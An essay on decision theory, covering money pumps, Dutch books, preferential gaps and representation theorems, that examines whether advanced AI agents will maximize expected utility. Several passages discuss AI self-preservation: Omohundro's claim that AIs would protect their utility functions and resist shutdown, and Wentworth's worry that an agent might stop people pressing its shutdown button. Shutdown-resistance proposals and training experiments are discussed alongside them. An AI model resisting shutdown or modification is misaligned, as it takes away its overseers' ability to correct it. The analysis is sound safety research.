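X gives him a better cup than Y on ball 1 and an equally good one on the other balls, so he should prefer X to Y. He should likewise prefer Y to Z and Z to X, which is again a strict cycle. If the balls are equally likely, we can see that something is wrong without a pump, because each gamble gives him each cup with probability 1/3 and all three are therefore the same lottery in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

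### Dutch books

Suppose a woman believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain and to degree 0.6 that it won't, and considers a $1 bet fair when its price matches her degree of belief. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she spends $1.20 to get $1. If both her degrees of belief were 0.4, a bookmaker could buy the two tickets from her for 80 cents and collect $1. She is safe from both schemes only if the two numbers add up to 1, as the laws of probability require.

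Conversely, nobody can make a Dutch book against an agent whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Each bet it considers fair has an expected gain of zero by its own probabilities, so any finite set of such bets does too. A set that lost money in every case would have a negative expected gain.

The argument assumes that the woman's price for a ticket doesn't depend on what she already holds. If she owns the rain ticket, she might notice that the two tickets together always pay $1, and decline to pay more than 40 cents for the other one. The argument also assumes that she buys and sells at the same price. A max–min agent whose probabilities for rain range from 0.4 to 0.6 will pay at most 40 cents for either ticket and won't sell either for less than 60 cents. Neither scheme works on this agent, although no single probability describes its bets.

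Even a successful Dutch book argument supports only the claim that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. The committee could have consistent probabilities for rain in Paris, Rome and the village and still have cyclic preferences among the three trips.

### Independence on a decision tree

Gustafsson's money pump for independence targets a common pattern of choice. A woman prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, because she might get nothing either way and $3 million is the better prize. This violates independence, since each gamble in the second comparison is a 2/3 chance of the corresponding option in the first, and otherwise nothing.

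Suppose she owns a ticket that gives her the 1/3 chance of $3 million in two stages. First, a draw cancels the ticket with probability 1/3. If the ticket isn't cancelled, a coin toss decides whether it pays. An exploiter makes her up to two offers.

1. Before the draw, he offers to leave her alone for $1.
2. If she refuses and the ticket survives the draw, he offers her $1 million for it.

At the second offer, she must choose between $1 million and an even chance of $3 million, so she would take the million. This assumes that she considers only what she can still get, not the options she passed up or the cancellation she escaped. Gustafsson calls this assumption decision-tree separability.

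Before the draw, she predicts by backward induction that she would accept the second offer. Refusing to pay the dollar therefore amounts to taking a 2/3 chance of $1 million. She prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million, so she pays, provided that a $1 fee is too small to change her preferences. Whatever the results of the draw and the toss, she ends up $1 poorer than if she had refused both offers. The pump is forcing, but it also depends on the assumption that she doesn't care whether chance decides the gamble in one stage or two.

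The pump shows only that mixing in a third lottery must not reverse a preference. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also requires that mixing never turn a strict preference into indifference. To rule this out, Gustafsson assumes transitivity and that making one possible prize slightly worse makes a lottery worse. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y but is indifferent between their mixtures with Z. If X is made slightly worse, but the agent still prefers it to Y, the mixture with X becomes worse than the mixture with Y. Mixing has then reversed a preference, so the pump applies. Mixing could also produce a preferential gap, but Gustafsson rules this out by assuming completeness.

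Ellsberg's bettor need not reverse any preference in this way, but Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, generalizes an argument by Howard Raiffa that also applies to her. Suppose a coin toss decides whether she holds a bet on "red or yellow" (heads) or a bet on black (tails). Whatever colour is drawn from the urn, she has a 1/2 chance of winning. After the toss, a dealer will offer to change "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", or black to red, for $2. She prefers the new bet in both cases, so she will pay if the fee is small enough. But switching whichever way the coin lands still gives her a 1/2 chance of winning whatever the colour, so she will have paid $2 for nothing. If the dealer offers before the toss to drop the later offer for $1, she should accept, although she could have kept her original position for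 free.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, requires an agent to avoid, in every finite decision tree, consequences that it could predict it would regret. He illustrates such regret with Savage's example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference seems trifling. The man then realizes that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car. Hammond proves that an agent can avoid such consequences in every tree if and only if its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and a strict form of the sure-thing principle.

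Hammond's definitions already guarantee completeness. He counts one option as at least as good as another if choosing it from the pair would not be regrettable. Since he assumes that at least one option in any pair is not regrettable, the agent ranks every pair. An agent with a preferential gap between two options would regret neither choice, so it counts as indifferent.

There is no true money pump for continuity. A traveller who puts avoiding a plane crash above everything else will pay $1 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, or even a one-in-a-trillion chance. Her payments may be foolish, but she gets something she wants for each one. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in the odds, though he concedes that this is less obvious than the irrationality of a sure loss. Bales calls the payments quasi-exploitation because she does not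 face a sure loss. So even if the money pumps for all the other axioms succeed, they do not exclude agents that rank lotteries by comparing lists of utilities in dictionary order.

### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed that an agent can escape these pumps by resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and carrying it out even when it would otherwise prefer to deviate. The woman with the ticket could plan to refuse both offers. If the ticket survives the draw, she turns down the million because that was the plan. She keeps her 1/3 chance of $3 million and pays nothing.

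Gustafsson asks what makes her turn down the million.

- If she still prefers the million, she is acting against her own preference, which he considers irrational.
- If adopting the plan has changed her preferences, she had to give up the original ones to avoid the loss, which is what the pump was meant to show.
- If the plan has made her unable to accept, she had an extra option at the start, like Odysseus when he had himself tied to the mast. The pump assumes that she has no such option, or that it costs too much.

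Defenders of resolute choice reply that the plan serves her ends, because she prefers its prospects to what she would have had without it. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason before the draw but is no longer one when she could have the million. Johanna Thoma argues that the pump relies on two standards of success, judging each choice by what the agent wants at that moment and the whole series by what it wanted at the start. An agent that violates independence cannot always meet both standards. Gustafsson takes this as evidence that the agent's preferences are irrational, since an expected utility maximizer can meet both.

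But someone who rejects independence can also reject separability, one of the standards. The woman cares about her risk of getting nothing in the gamble as a whole, including the branch in which the draw cancels her ticket. Independence rules out giving weight to that branch before the draw, and separability rules it out afterwards. Anyone who finds the first restriction unreasonable is likely to doubt the second, so the pump gives them little new reason to accept independence. The committee can't defend its cycle in this way because its trips involve no risk, so the case for banning cycles is stronger than the case for independence.

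### Refusing the first trade

The committee could also refuse to pay the first dollar. Arif Ahmed defends a policy of this kind, which he calls self-regulation. The agent avoids, as far as possible, any option that might lead, through permissible choices, to a result it would not have chosen from the full list of results at the start. The committee would never choose Paris less $1 from a list that also included Paris, Rome and the village, so it does not pay.

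Gustafsson replies that after refusing, the committee would go on to take Rome, and it prefers Paris less $1 to Rome. He also describes a more complicated pump, with chance events, in which every available option leads to something the agent would not have chosen at the start, so self-regulation gives no protection. Ahmed has responded that self-regulating agents avoid exploitation in the simpler pump even if they are irrational. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant to whether rationality forbids cyclic preferences, and he is right. But it does matter to whether an agent with cyclic preferences will actually lose money.

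### Redescribing the outcomes

Another defence is that the pump's outcomes are misdescribed. The committee may prefer Paris less $1 to Rome in general, but prefer Rome to "Paris less $1 when we could have kept Paris for free". It can then refuse to pay without acting against its preferences.

Redescribing the outcomes is sometimes clearly right. In an example by John Broome, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because turning down mountaineering to stay at home would be cowardly. These preferences look cyclic only if we treat staying at home as the same outcome in both comparisons. Machina describes a mother who has one treat and two children, and who would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. When the coin favours Abigail, the mother wants her to have the treat, although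 she did not prefer giving it to Abigail before the toss. Gustafsson explains this by treating Abigail getting the treat fairly as a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly.

If every difference between outcomes could count, however, no series of choices would violate transitivity, because we could always describe the outcomes more finely. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. He thinks it reasonable to care about cowardice and fairness, but not about having been money-pumped, because an option that an agent can no longer have, or knows they won't take, is a sunk cost.

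This rule makes the argument depend on a judgement about what is worth caring about. Gustafsson acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal theory of rationality. Most people would probably agree with him about sunk costs, but a person can care about them without violating the axioms.

### An objection from infinite series

Some philosophers object that money pumps prove too much, because an endless series of offers seems to exploit even an agent that just prefers more money to less. Suppose each trade gives the agent a little more than the last, and it can stop at any time, but if it never does, it must return everything and pay a fee. Each trade looks like an improvement, but the agent loses money if it accepts them all.

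Gustafsson replies that an agent with foresight cannot be rationally required to accept every trade. If it were, it would know at the start that accepting the first trade leads to a loss, and would refuse. But wherever it stops, it gives up a sure gain from continuing. So giving up a sure gain cannot by itself be a sign of irrationality. His arguments rely only on the narrower principle that one should not knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free.

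### The complete class theorem

In one setting, avoiding dominated strategies does imply maximizing expected utility. There are finitely many states and finitely many basic policies, each policy has a known utility in each state, and the agent may also randomize between policies. One policy dominates another if it has at least as much utility in every state and more in some state. By the complete class theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of nonzero probabilities to the states. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved a related result for statistical procedures under weak conditions.

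Suppose a man is deciding what to take on a walk:

| Policy | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take an umbrella | 6 | 6 |
| Take nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Wear a light jacket | 2 | 7 |

Neither of the other two policies beats the jacket in both states. But tossing a coin between the umbrella and nothing averages 3 if it rains and 8 if it stays dry, so the coin toss dominates the jacket. The jacket also doesn't maximize expected utility at any probability of rain, because it is better than the umbrella only if that probability is below 0.2 and better than taking nothing only if it is above 0.6.

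Plotting each policy as a point, with its utility in rain on one axis and its utility in dry weather on the other, shows why the theorem holds. Randomizing between two policies gives the points on the line between them. The undominated policies here lie on the line from the umbrella (6, 6) to nothing (0, 10), and every policy on that line satisfies 0.4 × (utility in rain) + 0.6 × (utility if dry) = 6. The jacket scores 5 by this formula. If 0.4 and 0.6 are taken as the probabilities of rain and dry weather, the formula gives expected utility, and the undominated policies have the highest. With more policies or states, the undominated edge of the set of points can have several flat parts, each with its own weights.

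The theorem derives probabilities but takes the utilities as given. It assumes the man already has a complete and transitive ranking of the results in each state. If he had a preferential gap between two results, we could not fill in the table with single numbers. The theorem also assumes he values a random choice at its average utility, so he already maximizes expected utility when the chances are known. The probabilities it derives need not be his beliefs, since taking nothing is best for any probability of rain up to 0.4.

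The theorem can also fail if there are infinitely many states. The forum post *Let's look for coherence theorems* describes a game in which the player may pass or name a whole number. A player who names a number wins unless it matches a hidden one. Passing is undominated, because any number the player names might be the hidden one. But whatever probabilities we assign, and however bad it is to lose, some number is so improbable that naming it has a higher expected utility than passing, so passing never maximizes expected utility.

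### A norm or a prediction

Gustafsson's arguments are meant to establish a norm. He assumes that if certain preferences would force an agent to choose irrationally in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation, because whether an agent is rational should not depend on luck. It therefore doesn't matter to him that the committee will probably never meet the salesman, or that its cyclic preferences might benefit it.

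Predicting whether an agent will lose its cyclic preferences requires knowing which trades it will be offered and how it will respond. Cyclic preferences cost an agent nothing if nobody offers it the right trades, so it may never have a reason to change them. Gustafsson cites an empirical finding that people do not let others pump them continually, and replies that people who avoid this by revising their preferences have learned the lesson of the arguments. But people might also avoid it by refusing to trade or by sticking to a plan, which Gustafsson rejects as irrational but which would save them money without changing their preferences.

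An agent that accepts separability and Gustafsson's limits on redescription therefore has a good reason, from the money pumps, to avoid cyclic preferences and violations of independence. To predict that an agent, artificial or otherwise, will obey the axioms, one must also show that it will be offered such trades and will change its preferences in response.

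## The argument that advanced artificial agents will maximize expected utility

Money pumps became part of an argument about machines in the late 2000s. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improving systems would converge on a design that comes from von Neumann's work on economics. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro 2008) added that almost all such systems would protect their utility functions from modification.

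Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, holds that every agent has weaknesses that others can exploit unless it behaves as if it maximizes expected utility. Markets and natural selection remove some of these weaknesses from people and animals, but only the ones that a competitor is already exploiting. An AI that can inspect and rewrite its own program would also look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. Omohundro expects it to remove them all, if doing so does not take too many resources.

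Yudkowsky's 2017 essay for Arbital extends the reasoning from cycles to quantities. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, and her second only if it is worth at most 2. No relative value of apples and oranges fits both, and she has 3 fewer apples than if she had never traded. Yudkowsky concludes that an advanced machine that isn't visibly working against its own goals will look to us, at least approximately, like an expected utility maximizer. He accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But people may be unable to spot the lapses of a much more capable machine, so it may make sense for them to treat it as coherent.

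The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that does not behave as if it maximizes expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced artificial agents will behave as if they maximize expected utility.

Omohundro also infers that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, but that inference depends on the robot's particular utility function, not just on its having one. *AI prediction case study 5* objected early on that even if agents that don't maximize expected utility are exploitable, it does not directly follow that an AI will be driven to become a maximizer, and that real agents can only approximate one.

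### What the cited theorems establish

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the theorems people had cited for the claim that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy, and concluded that none of them states this.

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | An agent that obeys certain axioms ranks options by expected utility | Any connection between breaking the axioms and losing something |
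| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability may accept a sure loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that obey certain axioms have the structure of probabilities | Any mention of preferences or losses |
| The complete class theorem | An undominated policy maximizes expected utility for some probabilities | Agents with incomplete or intransitive preferences, which the theorem excludes at the start |

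Omohundro had also offered his own derivation, which he said rested only on avoiding vulnerabilities. Thornley objects that it overlooks completeness. A money pump gives an agent a reason to avoid circular preferences, but preferences without cycles can still be incomplete. For example, the student who has no preference between law and philosophy, even after the lawyer's salary rises by $1,000, does not have circular preferences, but no utility function can represent the preferences the student does have.

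One critic replied that Thornley was disputing a word, because some theorems do show that a substantial conclusion follows from the absence of money pumps. Suppose an agent has a price for every change from one situation to another, which is negative if the agent would have to be paid to move. Suppose also that no round trip has a positive total price, since otherwise a salesman could profit by leading the agent through it. If the agent would pay to go from X to Y and from Y to Z, it must then demand payment to go from Z back to X. Thornley accepts this theorem, but it assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every change, and it only rules out cycles. The critic agreed, but answered that nobody lists every assumption when summarizing a theorem in English.

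Some of the confusion comes from the term "coherence theorem". Arbital's *Coherence theorems* uses it both for results that connect incoherence with dominated strategies and for results that map coherent beliefs or decisions onto a mathematical structure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is a coherence theorem only in the second sense, which does not support the argument about AI. Yudkowsky was more careful than many who cite him. In his essay for Arbital, he notes that his demonstrations are not really theorems and names the complete class theorem as the real argument. Anyone who relies on that theorem still needs a separate reason to expect advanced agents to have complete preferences, and neither side of the dispute denies this.

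*Let's look for coherence theorems* tries to state and prove the missing theorem. A player makes an endless series of choices while learning about a hidden state of the world, and may have preferential gaps between outcomes. The conjecture is that every undominated strategy maximizes expected utility for some probabilities and some utility function that respects the player's preferences. The game of avoiding a hidden whole number is a counterexample. For games in which only the first move matters, the post derives the conjecture from the complete class theorem. (This must assume finitely many available moves, since the number game could be played in a single move.) The post leaves open the case of games with a fixed maximum length.

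A proof for those games would not be enough for the argument about AI. It would match each strategy in each game with some utility function, but the function could differ from game to game. For example, the student might take the ordinary law job over philosophy in one game, and philosophy over the better-paid law job in another. A utility function that favours higher pay can fit either choice, but not both.

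Continuity is a further difficulty, since there is no true money pump against agents that violate it. Bales imagines an AI that promotes well-being and treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would pay a fixed sum to remove any chance of such suffering, however small. Even so, it need not be an easy target for swindlers who offer to prevent infinite suffering for £100, because it would have to ask whether they were lying and whether the money could do more against infinite suffering elsewhere. Bales suggests either using a model of AI that does without continuity, or keeping the axiom while remembering that it is a simplifying assumption.

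### The pump for preferential gaps

In 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump of a sort for agents who violate completeness. Suppose the student holds an offer of the better-paid law job, A. She can swap it for a philosophy job, B, and then swap B for the law job at the original salary, A−. She prefers A to A−, but has a gap between B and each law offer. Her preferences permit her to accept both swaps, and if she does, she loses $1,000 of salary.

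They also permit her to refuse either swap. Thornley therefore proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. If the student gives up A for B, she then refuses A−, because it is worse than A. Refusing doesn't leave her worse off by her own preferences, since she doesn't prefer A− to B.

The policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows in advance what offers it will get. Suppose the student has given up A and must now choose between X and Y, and the policy forbids X because X is worse than A. The policy would go against her preferences if Y were worse than X. But then, by transitivity, both options would be worse than A, and she would have foreseen this and kept A.

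Gustafsson could object that the student's choice depends on an option she can no longer have, which his principle of decision-tree separability forbids. The objection has force against the gambler who turns down $1 million because of an earlier plan, since she prefers the million. But the student has no preference between B and A−, so she needs some other way to choose, and her memory of A is at least as good as a coin toss. The objection is weaker still as a prediction about machines, because a program can keep a record of what it has turned down. Bales nevertheless suspects that some money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to model how an AI will behave, though he does not argue for this in detail.

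An agent can also miss a gain. Suppose the student starts with the ordinary law job and can swap it for philosophy, and then swap philosophy for the better-paid law job. If she accepts only strict improvements, she refuses the first swap and never gets the better-paid job. An agent that compares whole plans avoids this, because keeping the ordinary job is a worse plan than making both swaps.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turns these ideas into a general rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. Roughly, the agent rules out every plan that is worse than another available plan, then picks from the rest one that was not already worse than another at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Instead of transitivity, the proof needs only the weaker condition that no cycle of "at least as preferred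 as" contains a strict preference. It covers agents that use backward induction, including under uncertainty. It also covers agents that just re-plan at every step, as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

Agents with gaps in their preferences also need a way to compare gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two envelopes contains the law job and which contains the philosophy job, and someone then adds $1,000 to the salary in the left envelope. However the coin lands, the student does not prefer the job on the left to the one on the right, so a principle called Statewise Maximality permits her to take either envelope. But the left envelope gives her the same even chance of each job as the right one, with a higher salary. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she must therefore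 prefer it. An agent with a multi-utility representation correctly prefers the left envelope and still has a gap between the jobs.

### Acting as if the gaps were closed

Thornley's policy makes an agent's later choices depend on its earlier ones. Once the student has given up the better-paid law job for philosophy, she has to refuse the ordinary law job, as if she preferred philosophy to it. If enough such restrictions build up, she might choose like someone with complete preferences. People in this debate call the process trammelling.

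Petersen replies that no trammelling occurs if the student foresees her offers, because she is then choosing between whole plans. At the start, she could choose to keep A or to move to B for good, but she could never choose to end up with A−. He compares her to a mule that is hungry and thirsty and cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still picked the hay arbitrarily.

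Thornley had proposed giving AI systems a preferential gap between being shut down and continuing to run, so that they would have no reason to resist shutdown. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth objected that an agent following Petersen's rule might arbitrarily pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then actively stop people from pressing it.

This is a good objection to relying on a gap alone for safety, but it does less to support the claim that advanced agents will maximize expected utility. An indifferent maximizer that picks between A and B at random will reliably pick A after any improvement to A, whereas an agent with a gap may keep picking B about half the time. Nobody could tell the two apart from a single run, but developers can usually restart an agent many times, and could then tell them apart easily.

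Petersen's reply also depends on foresight. Suppose the student expects to choose only between A and B, takes B, and is then unexpectedly offered A−. Petersen extends the rule to forbid anything worse than an option the agent knew it could have had, so she has to stay with B, even though her plans never covered A−. So some trammelling occurs when new options turn up. Petersen proves a limit to this trammelling for agents whose options fall into separate classes, where they rank any two options in the same class but no two in different classes. Such an agent can always choose the best option in any class, because it cannot have turned down anything better.

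That condition is demanding. The student would presumably choose philosophy over a law job that paid nothing, so her options do not fall into two separate classes and the limit does not apply to her. The condition suits an artificial agent designed not to compare outcomes of one kind with outcomes of another.

Unforeseen offers can also make the policy work badly. In the comments on *Let's look for coherence theorems*, one reader imagines a woman who turns down her first suitor, finds all the later ones less appealing, and refuses them all because of the policy. If she has a gap between marrying any of them and staying single, she has not followed a dominated strategy. But it is hard to believe that a very capable agent would act this way.

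### A reason to close the gaps

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that agents with gaps in their preferences have an incentive to remove those gaps, even if nobody can force the agents into a loss. They model such an agent as two people, John and David, who share a pizza and change the topping only if both want to.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
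| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but have a gap between anchovy and each of the others. They receive random offers of other toppings. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they sometimes stay with mushroom when accepting both changes would have got them pepperoni.

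They can do better by signing a contract in advance under which each gives up his veto with a certain probability. Suppose that over many evenings John would use his veto 20 times and David would use his 40 times, never both on the same evening. If John gives up his veto completely and David gives up his with probability 1/2, about 20 evenings change from mushroom to anchovy and about 20 from anchovy to pepperoni. They eat anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell show that such a contract is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between a third option and each of them. If there are no such gaps, a utility function can represent the preferences by giving unranked options the same utility. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents will tend to complete their preferences.

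This argument is informal and has several acknowledged problems. The most serious is that John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If they looked ahead throughout, they would accept anchovy whenever they knew an offer of pepperoni would follow. Building on this, Thornley replies that an agent with foresight can get the gain without changing its preferences, while an agent without foresight doesn't notice that it has missed anything and so has no reason to change.

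The remaining case is a far-sighted developer, or training process, that shapes a short-sighted agent. Wentworth and Lorell mention this possibility, which seems the most relevant one for AI. Even here, filling a gap helps only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose an agent with a gap between A and B is equally likely to face either of two situations. In one, choosing B would later lead to an improved A, and in the other, choosing A would later lead to an improved B. Whether the developer makes the agent always choose A, always choose B or toss a coin, the agent has a 1/2 chance of missing the improvement.

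### Training agents to have gaps

A developer who can build an agent with gaps in its preferences can also add a rule for breaking ties. The resulting agent has complete preferences and is about as capable and perhaps simpler. Training might therefore produce complete preferences even if no argument shows that it must. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does, and those so far involve very simple agents.

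In 2024 Thornley and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where an agent could delay its own shutdown by pressing a button. Each agent went through the same world in a series of runs. Its reward for a run was the share it collected of the coins available in a run of that length, reduced for each earlier run of the same length in the series. A length that offered more coins therefore had no advantage. The agents learned to collect coins effectively within each length and to choose at random between short and long runs, even when one length offered more coins. This is the behavior expected of agents with a preferential gap between lengths.

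The experiment shows that ordinary training methods can produce this pattern, at least on a small scale. It doesn't show that the pattern would survive in a capable agent that also faced other pressures. Whether the agents maximize expected utility also depends on what we treat as an outcome. If each run is an outcome, the agents have gaps in their preferences. But choosing lengths at random is the way to maximize expected reward over a whole series of runs, so the agents are expected utility maximizers if each series is an outcome.

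In 2025 Thornley set out a version of the proposal in which an agent has preferences only between courses of events of the same length. He proved that, given some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how probable each length is. It would therefore have no reason to give up anything it values to make a longer course of events more likely. If training can produce such an agent, this would partly answer Wentworth's worry about shutdown.

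### Whether capable agents will avoid exploitation

An agent may avoid dominated strategies only because nobody makes it a series of offers that would exploit it. The argument requires that no possible series could exploit the agent, because otherwise the money pumps don't rule out every violation of the axioms. Developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, market competition will select the better ones, and AI will increasingly help to improve AI. Bales grants that all this may make systems less exploitable, but doubts that it will make them completely safe from exploitation.

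Bales points out that some institutions under heavy competitive pressure remain exploitable. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. A democracy can prefer X to Y under one government, Y to Z under the next and Z to X under a third. Presumably these weaknesses either do little harm or come with advantages that outweigh them. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms, perhaps because an agent with a more detailed picture of the world has more preferences to keep consistent. He regards these points as only suggestive. That seems right, because an AI might be able to rewrite its own mind, which a board of directors cannot do to its members.

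He argues mainly by weighing benefits against drawbacks. Someone who wanted to exploit an AI's cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, for example, would have to know about those preferences and have access to the mineral. Anyone that determined could probably find another method. Fraudsters lie, investors profit from knowing more than others, and states make threats, and these methods work even on agents that satisfy every axiom. Removing inconsistencies protects an agent less than it may seem to.

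Making an AI maximize expected utility takes effort that developers could spend on something else, such as making it better at understanding financial markets. Maximizing expected utility over a detailed description of the world also takes more computation than any real system has, so an agent would have to use a cruder description or an approximation.

Bales describes a less obvious problem for an AI that trains its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with consistent preferences must lack at least one of these. If it prefers A to C, it will spend resources to get A instead of C, and the original AI would consider that outcome worse. Omohundro expected an AI to repair its own preferences because it would see the inconsistency as a weakness, but an AI with inconsistent preferences may also have reasons to object to any particular repair.

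Bales concludes that complete immunity to exploitation probably isn't worth the resources it would take. Omohundro's prediction already depended on how many resources that would be, so the two disagree mainly about the amount. Nobody has measured it, and it may fall as AI systems do more of the work of improving AI. Bales thinks it is reasonable to make the weaker prediction that development will push AI systems towards approximating expected utility maximizers, especially in situations they often meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. This pressure is stronger against cyclic preferences than against gaps in preferences, because an agent that looks ahead can keep its gaps without losing anything to a money pump.

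## What a utility function tells us about the agent

If an agent obeys the axioms, some utility function represents its preferences. Concluding that the agent has beliefs and desires whose strengths match the numbers in the representation requires a further assumption about what produces those preferences, and concluding that it will steer the world towards some goal requires a further assumption about what they concern.

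### Holmes with Moriarty's mind

Meacham and Weisberg, who treat preferences as dispositions to choose, use Sherlock Holmes to illustrate the gap between preferences and mental states. Suppose Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, yet he still prefers to keep her safe and acts accordingly. A representation theorem derives probabilities and utilities from his preferences alone, so it assigns him the same ones as before, even though they no longer match his beliefs and desires.

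The theorem does not show that a person's mind must match his choices. That requires a further claim about psychology, and Meacham and Weisberg consider several candidates.

The boldest interpretation of a representation theorem is that people really have the degrees of belief and utilities that the theorem assigns to them. It implies that everyone maximizes expected utility. However, many people would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but wouldn't do it to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could still say that these shoppers maximize expected utility if we credit them with a special desire for large percentage discounts. But if we count every habit, impulse and bias as a desire, utility is just whatever is left of a preference after we factor out belief, and we can no longer use it to learn what people want.

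A more cautious claim is that a utility function would describe a person's mind if she obeyed the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg answer that people break the axioms so regularly that nobody has evidence about the minds of people who don't. Without such evidence, the claim is no better supported than the assertion that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires.

One can also define "degree of belief" and "utility" as whatever the theorem assigns. Nobody can refute a definition, but this one implies that people who break the axioms have no degrees of belief or utilities. People who obey the axioms maximize expected utility by definition, so there is no point in advising them to do it.

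The same gap affects attempts to justify expected utility maximization as a norm. The usual argument is that rational preferences obey the axioms, that anyone who obeys them can be represented as an expected utility maximizer, and that a rational person therefore maximizes expected utility. Suppose Jones has a glass of whisky in front of him. Given his beliefs and desires, drinking it has the highest expected utility, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. His preferences may still match those of a puritan who maximizes expected utility, in which case Jones satisfies every axiom without maximizing his own expected utility. To call him irrational, we have to assume that the puritan's utilities are really his, and Holmes's case shows that that assumption needs an argument.

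A defender could settle for the conclusion that a rational person acts as if she maximized expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this only repeats the demand to obey the axioms. Their objection is fair if the aim is to justify that demand, but the "as if" conclusion is still useful because it lets us calculate preferences between gambles that nobody has asked the agent about.

### Different beliefs behind the same preferences

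The philosopher David Christensen tried to repair the argument for probabilistic beliefs by adding a norm instead of a psychological claim. He proposed that someone who is more confident of rain than of snow ought to prefer a prize if it rains to the same prize if it snows. Savage had used such preferences to define greater confidence. Christensen allows that a person can have the confidence without the preference, as Holmes does after the blow, but considers this irrational. If her preferences also obey the axioms, only one probability function ranks events as her bets do. Christensen concludes that her degrees of belief ought to match that function.

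Meacham and Weisberg point out that this does not follow. Only one *probability* function fits her preferences, but many functions that break the laws of probability rank events in the same order. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, had already shown that preferences that fit probabilistic beliefs also fit non-probabilistic ones, if the agent combines them with her utilities by a different rule.

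*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* works through Zynda's example, in which 9p + 1 replaces every probability p. Suppose the traveller thinks rain has a probability of 0.3. On the new scale, rain gets 3.7, dry weather gets 7.3 and a certainty gets 10. These numbers are not just probabilities in larger units, because 3.7 and 7.3 add up to 11. The new decision rule multiplies each utility by the new degree of belief and then subtracts the utility once. For an act with a utility of 5 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, the two rules give:

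- Expected utility: 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.5.
- Zynda's rule: (3.7 × 5 − 5) + (7.3 × 10 − 10) = 76.5.

The second result is nine times the first for every act, so both rules rank all acts the same way. The traveller's preferences therefore cannot show whether her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

Perhaps the two sets of numbers describe the same beliefs on different scales, as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Zynda held that only the order is real. On his view, the traveller does think rain more likely than snow, but there is no fact about whether she thinks it much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that the size of the difference helps explain how people think. Nobody has to deliberate about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. Choosing between a bet that Bush is an alien and a bet that Dick Cheney is one would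 take longer, presumably because the difference in confidence is smaller.

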